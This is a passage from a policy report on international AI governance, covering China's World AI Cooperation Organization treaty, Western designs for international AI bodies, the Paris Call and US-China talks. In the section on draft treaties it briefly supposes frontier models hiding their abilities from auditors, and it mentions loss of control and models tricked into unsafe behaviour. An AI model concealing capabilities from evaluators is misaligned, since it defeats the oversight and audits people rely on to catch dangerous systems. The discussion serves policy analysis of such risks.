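Beijing evidently tolerates these ideas. The internet regulator organises the conference that published the report, and according to AI Safety in China, the report could influence the regulator's views. The experts can also make their case abroad. In April 2026, Zeng and Xue Lan joined American and Canadian-based scholars in publicly warning about existential risk at a Capitol Hill event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026). But the government has not publicly committed to giving an outside body a say over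 when Chinese developers must stop, which is the part of Zeng's design that would matter most in a crisis.

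## The Chinese government's proposal for an international AI organisation

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 ends with China's support for discussions within the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI" and to coordinate work on the major questions of AI development, security and governance. This commits China only to a discussion and leaves open what the institution would do, who could join, and whether it would have any power over a developer. The wording could describe either a panel of scientists or an inspectorate that could shut down a data centre.

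Chinese officials repeated the idea during 2024, but in weaker terms. Foreign Minister Wang Yi still spoke of an institution in March. The declaration that the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published in July called for a global governance "mechanism", and Wang also asked for a mechanism at the UN in September. The Chinese word for an institution, *jigou* (机构), implies an office and staff, while a mechanism, *jizhi* (机制), can be as little as a regular meeting. By September, governments were settling on a scientific panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, so China may have seen little point in pushing a third design in the same talks. In all these texts, the institution or mechanism would belong to the UN.

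### From Li Qiang's speech to a signed agreement

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by proposing a world AI cooperation organisation. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), the aim was to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable. The institution proposed in 2023 had been meant to "govern" AI rather than "cooperate" on it. Before other governments had negotiated anything, Chinese officials said they were considering Shanghai for the new organisation's headquarters.

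On the same day, China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding list of 13 points. Most concern development, such as computing infrastructure, data, open-source communities and AI in industry. The one point about safety calls for timely risk assessment, management that differs by type and level of risk, a testing system, and the sharing of information about threats. This is more practical than anything on safety in the 2023 Initiative, though the plan sets no thresholds or deadlines. The plan also backs the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, so in July 2025 China was supporting the UN bodies while proposing its own organisation. That November, China was still submitting the text of the 2023 Initiative to a UN science commission (China, 2025).

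President Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, in South Korea. He hoped the organisation would help to make AI a public good for the international community. It is much harder for the bureaucracy to drop a proposal that Xi has made in front of foreign leaders than one made by a premier. Apart from China and Russia, only four APEC members (Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam) are known to have signed up.

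In June 2026 the government said it was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signing came less than a year after Li's speech. The UN took about as long to agree on the terms of its panel and dialogue, but it had to satisfy 193 governments, while China could invite those that were already interested.

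### Who signed and who stayed out

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, of which 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reports 38 by November but doesn't name the additional country.

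SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate is high for population, since national figures add up to about two-fifths of the world total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

WAICO's founders do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Thailand is not a founder either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference where Xi presented WAICO. Kenya is the only founder that was also in the original network of AI safety institutes. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. The list of founders only partly supports this, since India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but have not signed.

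A commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university of public service, attributes the American absence to Washington's hostility to AI regulation, and the European absence to the EU's AI Act and a European approach based on human rights. The first explanation is weak because WAICO doesn't regulate anything. A simpler explanation is that the US is reluctant to join an organisation that a rival designed and hosts. The second explanation fits the EU better than Europe as a whole. Serbia and Georgia belong to the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, and Georgia had also signed the Council's convention on AI.

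Chinese sources already call the signatories founding members, but signing does not make a state a party to the agreement. Three states must ratify it before it enters into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision that stated no reservations. EconoTimes reported four days later that China was the first of the 38 signatories to approve the agreement, and that preparations for full operation were continuing. In mid-November, WAICO had a headquarters city but still needed two more ratifications to exist in law.

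### What the agreement provides

Magliveras has published an article-by-article account of the agreement. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all
- to widen international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development
- to bridge the AI divide by making the technology easier to obtain
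- to address the risks and effects of AI collectively and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. It tasks the organisation with matching supply and demand among members, supporting capacity building, and aligning members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The organisation should also encourage scientific cooperation and open-source development, promote global governance that converges with the UN process, and work with other international organisations.

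Matching supply and demand is the most unusual of these. If Tanzania's agriculture ministry wanted a model that recognises crop diseases and answers farmers in Swahili, for example, WAICO could put it in touch with a developer in Hangzhou, a laboratory in Brazil that has the plant images, and perhaps a lender. This would be useful to a small ministry, and it would bring business to members with something to sell. China has by far the most to sell.

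Article 5 establishes two organs for WAICO, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", though the chairperson's powers are to be set out in later rules. The Council may also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and admit non-members and international organisations as observers.

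Article 9 requires members to pay annual contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes and another for the least developed countries. Magliveras finds this choice puzzling. It may have spared the drafters from negotiating a new scale, and the Council can take each member's wealth into account. WAICO may also earn revenue from its projects and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve such gifts, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard matters because a company could help fund the organisation that introduces it to customers. A rule barring donors from bidding on projects would be stronger, and the Council could still adopt one in its financial regulations.

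Any state may apply to join under Article 10, but the Council must approve its membership. Under Article 17, a member that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice and still owes whatever it has already promised to pay. Because leaving is easy, joining is less risky, but WAICO could not hold a large member to an unwelcome decision for long.

### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, the Council can act only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. It first makes "every effort" to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it.

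With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.33, so the quorum is 20. If only those 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so a proposal needs 14 votes. The same sums for other sizes give:

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras's figures of 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three both fall short of two-thirds, since 13 out of 20 is 65% and one out of two is 50%. A single member could decide alone in a Council of three only if every other member present abstained, because abstaining members normally don't count as voting.

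China has no veto under this rule, unlike in the Security Council. If all 29 original signatories ratified and voted, ten could block a proposal, so China would need nine allies to do so. It will probably seldom need to gather votes, because it hosts the organisation and can offer members training and technology outside it. Few members would want to risk losing that help over a dispute about technical standards.

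WAICO's agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so once two more states ratify, a Council of three could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, each by two votes. The other 35 signatories would then join an organisation whose working rules they had no vote on. China could avoid most of this problem by delaying the first plenary until many more states had ratified. Magliveras thinks the drafters chose three ratifications so that WAICO could start early, and warns that its future would be in doubt if the number stayed low. The agreement can also take effect with China as the only leading AI power among its members. The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, required 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of the five countries that mattered most for nuclear technology.

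### How far WAICO deals with frontier risk

The fourth purpose in Article 2 is broad enough to cover weapons misuse and loss of control, but none of the functions in Article 3 is aimed at either. WAICO has no stated task of testing frontier models, receiving incident reports, setting red lines or checking what a developer has done. RCC is a communications body with six member states in WAICO. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) sums up the main functions as technical standards, interoperability and support for open source, and many of the members probably see them that way too.

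WAICO could do little if, for example, testers found that a newly released Chinese open-weight model helped unskilled people make a pathogen. The subject would fall within its purposes, and a member could ask the Council to discuss it. But the next regular plenary might be ten months away. The functions in Article 3 don't include warning other members or examining a company's model, and the Council could apparently only give advice.

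China has also given possible members a reassurance that makes the organisation less likely to gain stronger powers. The business news service Yicai, citing the state broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that membership would not bring "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. This promise doesn't strictly exclude halting a dangerous training run, which a government could accept as a necessary limit. But China clearly meant to assure governments that joining would not burden them, and they would have reason to feel misled if the Council soon asked for inspections.

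WAICO is limited to civilian AI, so it also excludes military cyber weapons, as do the UN panel and dialogue. The boundary between civilian and military is hard to draw for general-purpose systems, because a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to a bank's defenders and a military hacking unit. A member could therefore call almost any awkward question about such a model a military matter.

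Xi's promises at the launch were also about access. Caixin Global reports that China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, set up cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and deploy an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. With about 130 developing countries, that is fewer than eight training places per country per year. Eight well-chosen regulators could make a real difference in a small state if China taught them to test models as well as use them. Xi also promised better laws and standards to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase that Chinese officials have used for years.

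WAICO could reduce frontier risk through shared model testing, without any new powers. In CEIAS's expert discussion *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová refers to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She suggests that the world would be safer if WAICO encouraged better testing as these models spread. A working group could, for example, write a common test of whether models help with biological weapons, and members could refuse to buy or host any model that failed. Chinese developers want those customers, so they would have a commercial reason to pass. Such a test could be a first step towards the mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability that Guterres asked for at the launch.

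But WAICO's support for open source works against this. Alicia García Herrero of the investment bank Natixis argues in the same discussion that China wants open-weight models to become the global default because they undercut American companies that sell access. WAICO would help distribute such models, so it needs a rule for those that are too dangerous to release openly. The functions in Article 3 do not include writing one.

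### A rival to the UN or a support for it

The 2023 Initiative favoured discussing a new institution within the UN, whereas WAICO began with an invitation from one government. Caixin Global describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, told CEIAS that China uses talk of "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions that it leads. Caster expects WAICO to spread Chinese ideas about state control of information through the officials it trains and the networks it builds, even if it never replaces an existing forum.

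In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Arindrajit Basu (2026) describes a wider change in Chinese diplomacy, from building infrastructure and writing the standards for it to reshaping global norms and institutions. Magliveras cites Basu as suggesting that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. On this reading, China still needs the UN because it wants its ideas taken up there. Members would agree on a text in Shanghai, perhaps on open-source AI or each state's right to set its own rules, and then present it together at the UN in New York or Geneva as the view of 38 governments. Blablová similarly expects WAICO to give China a "standing constituency" for its UN positions.

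This account seems more plausible, though it is still untested. Thirty-eight states are just under a fifth of the UN's members, so they could not carry a General Assembly vote alone. China also found 143 co-sponsors for its July 2024 resolution without any such organisation. WAICO could add a permanent staff to draft proposals and settle differences among members before UN talks begin. Wealthier countries already do much of this through the OECD and the G7.

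The Chinese government replies that WAICO practises multilateralism and answers a request from developing countries. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported that officials at the June press conference called it "a concrete action" in response to the Global South. They can cite the agreement, which binds the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and makes convergence with the UN process one of its functions. Yicai's report lists support for the UN among three priorities, along with putting the Global Digital Compact into practice. Guterres helped the government's case by calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

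The reply is partly fair. States may found organisations outside the UN, and WAICO, unlike the G7, invites every state to apply. Magliveras, who is critical of the UN's efforts, adds that its current work on AI cannot lead to binding rules. But Guterres spoke as a guest, and his remark does not give WAICO a mandate from the General Assembly. He also told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO is open to any nation, but most have not joined, and China itself argued for the UN on the grounds that only a universal organisation could be fair.

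WAICO's overlap with the UN's work is a more practical difficulty. Guterres said at the launch that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity building, and that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI. WAICO's first priority is also capacity building, so the two may ask the same donors for money and the same overworked ministries for staff. The UN network could, for instance, run general training while WAICO finds suppliers for particular projects. According to Yicai, the members will explore cooperation with the UN once WAICO is running. The nuclear agency is also formally independent of the UN, but under an agreement with the UN it reports to the General Assembly every year. If WAICO's members accepted a similar duty, governments that stayed out could at least question what it does.

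## Western proposals for an international AI body, compared by function

Several Western designs for an international AI body include inspectors and power over developers, both of which WAICO lacks, but Western governments have not built any of them. Most of the designs date from the spring and summer of 2023, before China published its Global AI Governance Initiative. They differ from one another about as much as they differ from China's design.

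### Four institutions for eight jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first listed eight jobs that might need doing internationally, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and then grouped them into four institutions that could do them. Its eleven authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what frontier systems can do and what might go wrong. Ideally, every region would have seats on its main decision-making bodies, while scientists would dominate the working groups. The commission would have no power over anyone. Ho and colleagues doubt that it could match the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has far more research to summarise. One of the panel's assessments had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000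 papers. Because so little of the science on AI risk is settled, government-nominated experts would also find it harder to resist political pressure.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Governments could run it alone or with companies and civil society. The mildest monitoring would have states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, and the most intrusive would send inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. They also warn that standards take a long time to write, and that a model can go from "frontier" to outdated and widely available within a year.

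A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that commercial developers serve badly. It is modelled on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative could keep prices fair, support neglected languages and pay for training. China's Action Plan of September 2024 made a similar offer, but without the conditions that Ho and colleagues would attach. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only states that accept common safety rules.

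An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models, so they could work together on safety. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, the leading developers and civil society groups to start it, and wanted broad membership later. Companies might refuse to take part, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems.

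Ho and colleagues' paper is most useful for showing that "an international AI body" can mean four different kinds of institution, only one of which might carry out inspections. They don't claim that this is the best way to divide the work.

### OpenAI's inspectorate and the certification of countries

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's three most senior leaders published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, demand audits, test compliance with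 safety standards, restrict deployment and require a given level of security.

This agency would be stronger than the IAEA, which it is named after. The IAEA checks that nuclear material has not gone missing but cannot limit how much electricity a country's reactors produce, whereas OpenAI's agency could limit how widely a company released its product. The post also proposed that the agency concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. That would suit Beijing, which does not want to negotiate its content rules with foreigners. But OpenAI's leaders did not say which states would belong, how they would vote, or what would happen if a government refused inspectors. OpenAI also committed itself to very little by calling for an agency that the world will need "eventually".

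In August 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and a large group of co-authors offered a less intrusive design in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. It would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation audits each country's regulator to see whether it has adopted the standards and enforces them.
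3. Certified countries refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also refuse to sell uncertified countries specialised chips.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. Ho and colleagues point out that states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The design protects secrets well because foreign auditors examine a regulator's work and don't need to see inside a model. But for the same reason, a good regulator could miss one very dangerous model and still keep its certificate.

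The sanction is also much more credible against a small country than a large one. If the organisation withdrew America's or China's certificate, the other members would have to give up a large share of the world's AI products, and many would probably look for an excuse not to. The Beijing red lines, which scientists signed seven months later, rely on nearly the same sanction and so have the same weakness.

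### Two kinds of CERN and two kinds of scientific report

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva where European states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. A "CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that studies other people's models, like Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, or one that builds frontier systems itself. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most radical version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would halt all such work elsewhere.

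A monopoly would end the race between companies and between countries, but it would also put the most powerful technology in one laboratory, under whichever governments controlled it. Other states would have to trust those governments. China seems unlikely to accept that for a laboratory in California, or the United States for one in Shanghai. A safety laboratory would require much less trust, but it would not end the race.

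Proposals for a scientific panel have split in a similar way. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that no single panel could do all the assessment needed. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later, but a full assessment takes five to seven years, which is far too long for frontier AI.

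Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. Scientists and governments would write a slow, broad one at the UN that also covered AI's benefits, and independent scientists would write a faster, annual one on only the risks of advanced AI. The UN report would be broad because a report only about risk could alienate countries that want to build up their own AI industries, such as China and France. The co-authors included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later co-led the World Internet Conference report, so this "Western" proposal already drew on some knowledge of Beijing's thinking.

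### What Western governments set up instead

Britain commissioned the **International AI Safety Report** at Bletchley with the support of the other governments there, including China's, and Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work, but leaves policy to governments.

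For the interim version, a panel with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent. Zeng Yi was China's nominee. The Irish member objected that the tone was "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues list other limits: the British government alone set the procedures, the chair had full editorial control, and the writers used only published sources, so they could not draw on what companies knew privately about their own models. Even so, the report is the one Western-led project on frontier risk in which China has had a recognised place from the start. Together with the UN's scientific panel, it provides roughly the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues wanted.

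The **Council of Europe convention**, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must assess risks to these values, give people ways to challenge decisions, and allow for bans on some uses. The convention has no inspectors and was not written to address pathogens or AI systems that escape human control.

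Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, attributes the convention's two largest gaps to its two most powerful negotiators, the United States and the EU. The United States would not accept binding duties for private companies, so each party chooses how to deal with companies. The EU would not include national security. American officials had wanted to include it, partly to keep out governments such as China's, which could not then have joined without accepting limits on how their security services use AI. At least one of the convention's main drafters was therefore not seeking a universal treaty.

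Many European governments preferred a modest text that many countries would sign to an ambitious one that few would. The resulting text is modest, but few countries have signed it so far. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, and only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay are from outside the Council's region. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but nobody else had by October.

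The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for loss of control and for cyber, biological and similar weapons, and will publish the non-sensitive results in a shared format. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. Companies and governments will share information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

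The list of signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies and notes that others may join. The Dutch copy, from the following day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not.

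*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA rightly criticized the declaration as weak, since it sets no common limit on risk and no deadline. But OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, which gives the declaration some influence over American frontier models that no American official has promised, for as long as the two companies allow it.

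### Two draft treaties from 2025

Private groups have proposed much stronger international oversight than governments have. In March 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier proposals and combined them into a "conditional" treaty. Developers could work freely below a threshold of computing power. Above it, auditors would examine their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. This would turn the existing institutes, which advise and test, into something like regulators.

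MIRI, the American institute that campaigns on extinction risk, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, well below what the leading models of 2023 required. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than about 16 top-end chips of that period into monitored facilities. The coalition would also ban some kinds of research, because better methods could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one. MIRI's authors accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

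The two drafts differ on when danger can be recognised. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty would let a developer build a powerful model but require it to stop if the audit went badly. MIRI's draft would not allow the model to be built. If audits can reliably detect a dangerous model, the conditional treaty provides most of the safety while restricting development much less. It provides very little safety if a model can hide its abilities from auditors, which the Beijing red line on deception was meant to prevent.

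### Six functions compared

The Chinese expert column in this table relies mainly on the World Internet Conference report and the Venice statement, which Western experts helped to write, so it is not purely Chinese. If the column were based only on Tsinghua and Alibaba's draft, most of it would be empty.

| Function | Chinese government | Chinese experts | Western proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Supports the UN's scientific panel and assessment by each country | A UN panel helps to classify risks, and countries test frontier models jointly | Independent scientists report every year, and a UN panel works more slowly alongside them |
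| Setting standards | A UN framework of compatible standards, with WAICO aligning its members' standards | A UN platform sets common standards | A new organisation sets them, or a group of willing governments and companies does |
| Inspecting | No proposal for foreign inspection | International monitoring, and public evaluations of each country's record | Anything from self-reporting to inspectors in data centres |
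| Joint research | Joint laboratories, mostly for development | Worldwide funding for research on safety and verification | A shared safety laboratory, or a laboratory that also builds frontier systems |
| Sharing access | Training, infrastructure and open-source models for all countries | Equal access, with international rules on sensitive resources | A public-private partnership, probably with conditions |
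| Responding to emergencies | Sharing information about threats | Talks between leaders, then a joint halt | Early warning in the Paris Call, and a power to pause in the conditional treaty |

Surprisingly, the eight functions Ho and colleagues list do not include responding to emergencies, and their proposed institutions would mostly act before a crisis or study it afterwards. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group did describe a sequence from detection to a halt, but left out the threshold and the vote.

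### A model that helps to make a pathogen

Suppose a company's own testers find, two weeks before release, that its new model would give an amateur serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company is in a country with frontier developers and has not yet published the model's weights.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who decides | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's proposals | The home government, and others if it chooses to tell them | The home government | The home government |
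| World Internet Conference report | Other countries and the UN's scientific panel | Senior officials or heads of government together | Each government, within its own law |
| International AI Safety Report | Readers of a later edition, if somebody publishes the finding | Nobody | Nobody |
| Paris Call | National authorities and perhaps other signatories | The company and its national authority | The company, by shutting the model down |
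| Certification of countries | The national regulator | The national regulator | The regulator, or trading partners if it keeps failing |
| OpenAI's agency | The agency, through its own tests and audits | The agency | The agency, by restricting deployment |
| Conditional treaty | The auditors and the network of institutes | The network | The network, by ordering a pause |

MIRI's draft treaty does not fit into the table because the company would probably have already broken the treaty by training such a large model. But the treaty's cap might not help if the model were a specialised biology tool, since such tools can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

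Under most of these arrangements, nobody outside the company learns of the problem until the company reports it. Only the agency, the auditors and the joint testers described in the World Internet Conference report could find it themselves. A company two weeks from a profitable release has a strong incentive to rerun the test and hope for a better result. Early outside testing therefore matters more in this case than who makes the final decision.

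The home government usually has to enforce a decision, whoever formally makes it. Officials from an international agency cannot enter a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou against the wishes of the local police. But an agency can alert other countries to a problem they might never hear of under the Chinese government's current proposals. If it publicly asks a government to stop a release and the government does nothing, other countries can tighten their screening of orders for synthetic DNA, block the company's products and prepare their hospitals.

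As with other incident reports, every government should learn from the warning how severe the danger is, but only a few vetted testers should see the method.

If the company had already published the weights, no arrangement in the table could undo the damage. This is the best argument for including the power to delay a release in any agreement, whatever else it leaves out. The Paris Call acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open models, but its signatories make no specific commitments about the problem.

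### "The West wants safety, China wants development"

Three rows of the table support this common contrast. The Chinese government has proposed nothing on foreign inspection and very little on emergencies, but has made detailed offers on access. Some Western designs would give outsiders real power over developers.

But the contrast usually depends on comparing Western researchers with Chinese officials. The gap between governments is much smaller. No Western government has accepted foreign inspectors in its developers' data centres either. The Paris Call leaves oversight to national authorities, and its opening paragraph praises AI as a source of economic progress in terms a Chinese diplomat might use. The Council of Europe convention is about human rights rather than frontier safety or development. Among experts, Zeng's group asks for more international authority in a crisis than Ho and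 colleagues do.

The proposals differ more clearly on access to AI. Chinese official texts treat it as every country's right. In Ho and colleagues' paper, it can also be a reward for accepting safety rules, and Trager and colleagues' paper goes further by proposing to deny trade to countries without a certificate. An African government could easily see the Western version as similar to the export controls that China complains about, while a biosecurity specialist would see the Chinese version as handing out a dangerous technology with no conditions. Both concerns have merit, and a compromise could attach conditions only to the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

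Western proposals also differ from one another on basic questions. MIRI would stop frontier development, the consortium would restrict it to one laboratory, and OpenAI would let many companies continue under supervision. Trager's group would have the international body inspect regulators, while OpenAI would have it inspect AI systems. During the convention talks, the United States and the European Union initially disagreed on whether to cover security services. Chinese officials therefore face at least four Western proposals for an international AI body, and the governments with the power to create one have endorsed none of them.

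### A small club or universal membership

People often confuse two kinds of small club. A club of like-minded states, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes or the signatories of the Paris Call, agrees easily because its members already trust one another. A club of frontier states consists of the countries whose companies build the most capable systems, whether or not they get on, so it would have to include both the United States and China. The case for a small club on frontier risk is a case for the second kind, because the first leaves out at least one government whose developers could cause a disaster.

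The best argument for a club of frontier states is that only its members can stop a dangerous release. In the pathogen case, two or three governments could compare evidence within days and each give an order to its own companies. Adding 190 more governments would cause delay and leaks without adding any power to halt the model. Ho and colleagues similarly expect that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first.

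The best argument for universal membership is that the club's control weakens over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous ability that costs $100 million to create today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. By then, dozens of countries would have companies that could afford it. If a rule bound only the original members, a reckless developer could avoid it by registering in another country. Ho and colleagues also warn that clubs can find it harder to enlist other countries later.

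The two arguments apply to different periods, which suggests starting with the frontier states and widening the agreement before the ability spreads. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a precedent. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it still has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Many did so because they thought the standards served their own interests, and others because they feared being blacklisted. Poorer countries have long complained about rules that they did not write and can hardly afford to apply.

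An AI club could avoid some of that resentment by publishing its conditions for joining on the first day, giving non-members seats on the committee that writes the standards, and paying for the regulators that poorer countries would need. China's emphasis on capacity building is useful for frontier safety here, because a country without trained testers cannot enforce a limit.

Universal bodies should meanwhile keep the functions that don't require secrets or quick orders, such as assessing risk, issuing public warnings and sharing the benefits of safe systems. The convention's record is a reason not to ask them for much more at the beginning. To attract countries from around the world, its negotiators weakened the duties on companies, but two years later it had one ratification. A club of frontier states could set stricter limits, but it would be worth very little unless the United States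 and China both joined, which is a worse problem than slow ratification.

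## Government talks between China and the United States

The United States and China, the two countries that a club of frontier AI states would have to include, have discussed AI directly but intermittently since 2024. These are Track 1 talks, so the participants can, in principle, commit their governments.

### What two governments can do alone

China and the United States can discuss military AI and nuclear warheads with each other, whereas the newer international bodies (the UN's panel and dialogue, and WAICO) exclude military AI. The two governments can also keep their talks secret, which matters when an official has to describe a weakness in a model or admit a mistake. They can bargain across subjects too, for example by trading a concession on AI for one on tariffs.

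Talks between two countries also break off easily. China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A UN body has its own staff and calendar, so it keeps meeting during such disputes. It can ask a third party to judge a disputed fact, such as whose model caused an accident. It also gives a seat to countries like Brazil and Kenya, which are left out of talks between China and the United States.

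Both presidents accept the two-way format for now, which is a big practical advantage. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China still promotes the UN and WAICO, but it evidently doesn't regard them as substitutes for talks with the United States.

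### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed on AI talks in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which also included officials from the ministries and agencies that deal with AI in China. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they expected no joint statement and would not negotiate over US restrictions on technology exports.

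The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, and both called it constructive. The United States stressed that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". It also wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of managing competition. In its account, China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

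Neither delegation could give the other what it asked for, because Chhabra had no mandate to relax chip controls and Yang could not change how China's security services use AI. Each side did hear the other's concerns from officials, which was probably all anyone could expect from a first round.

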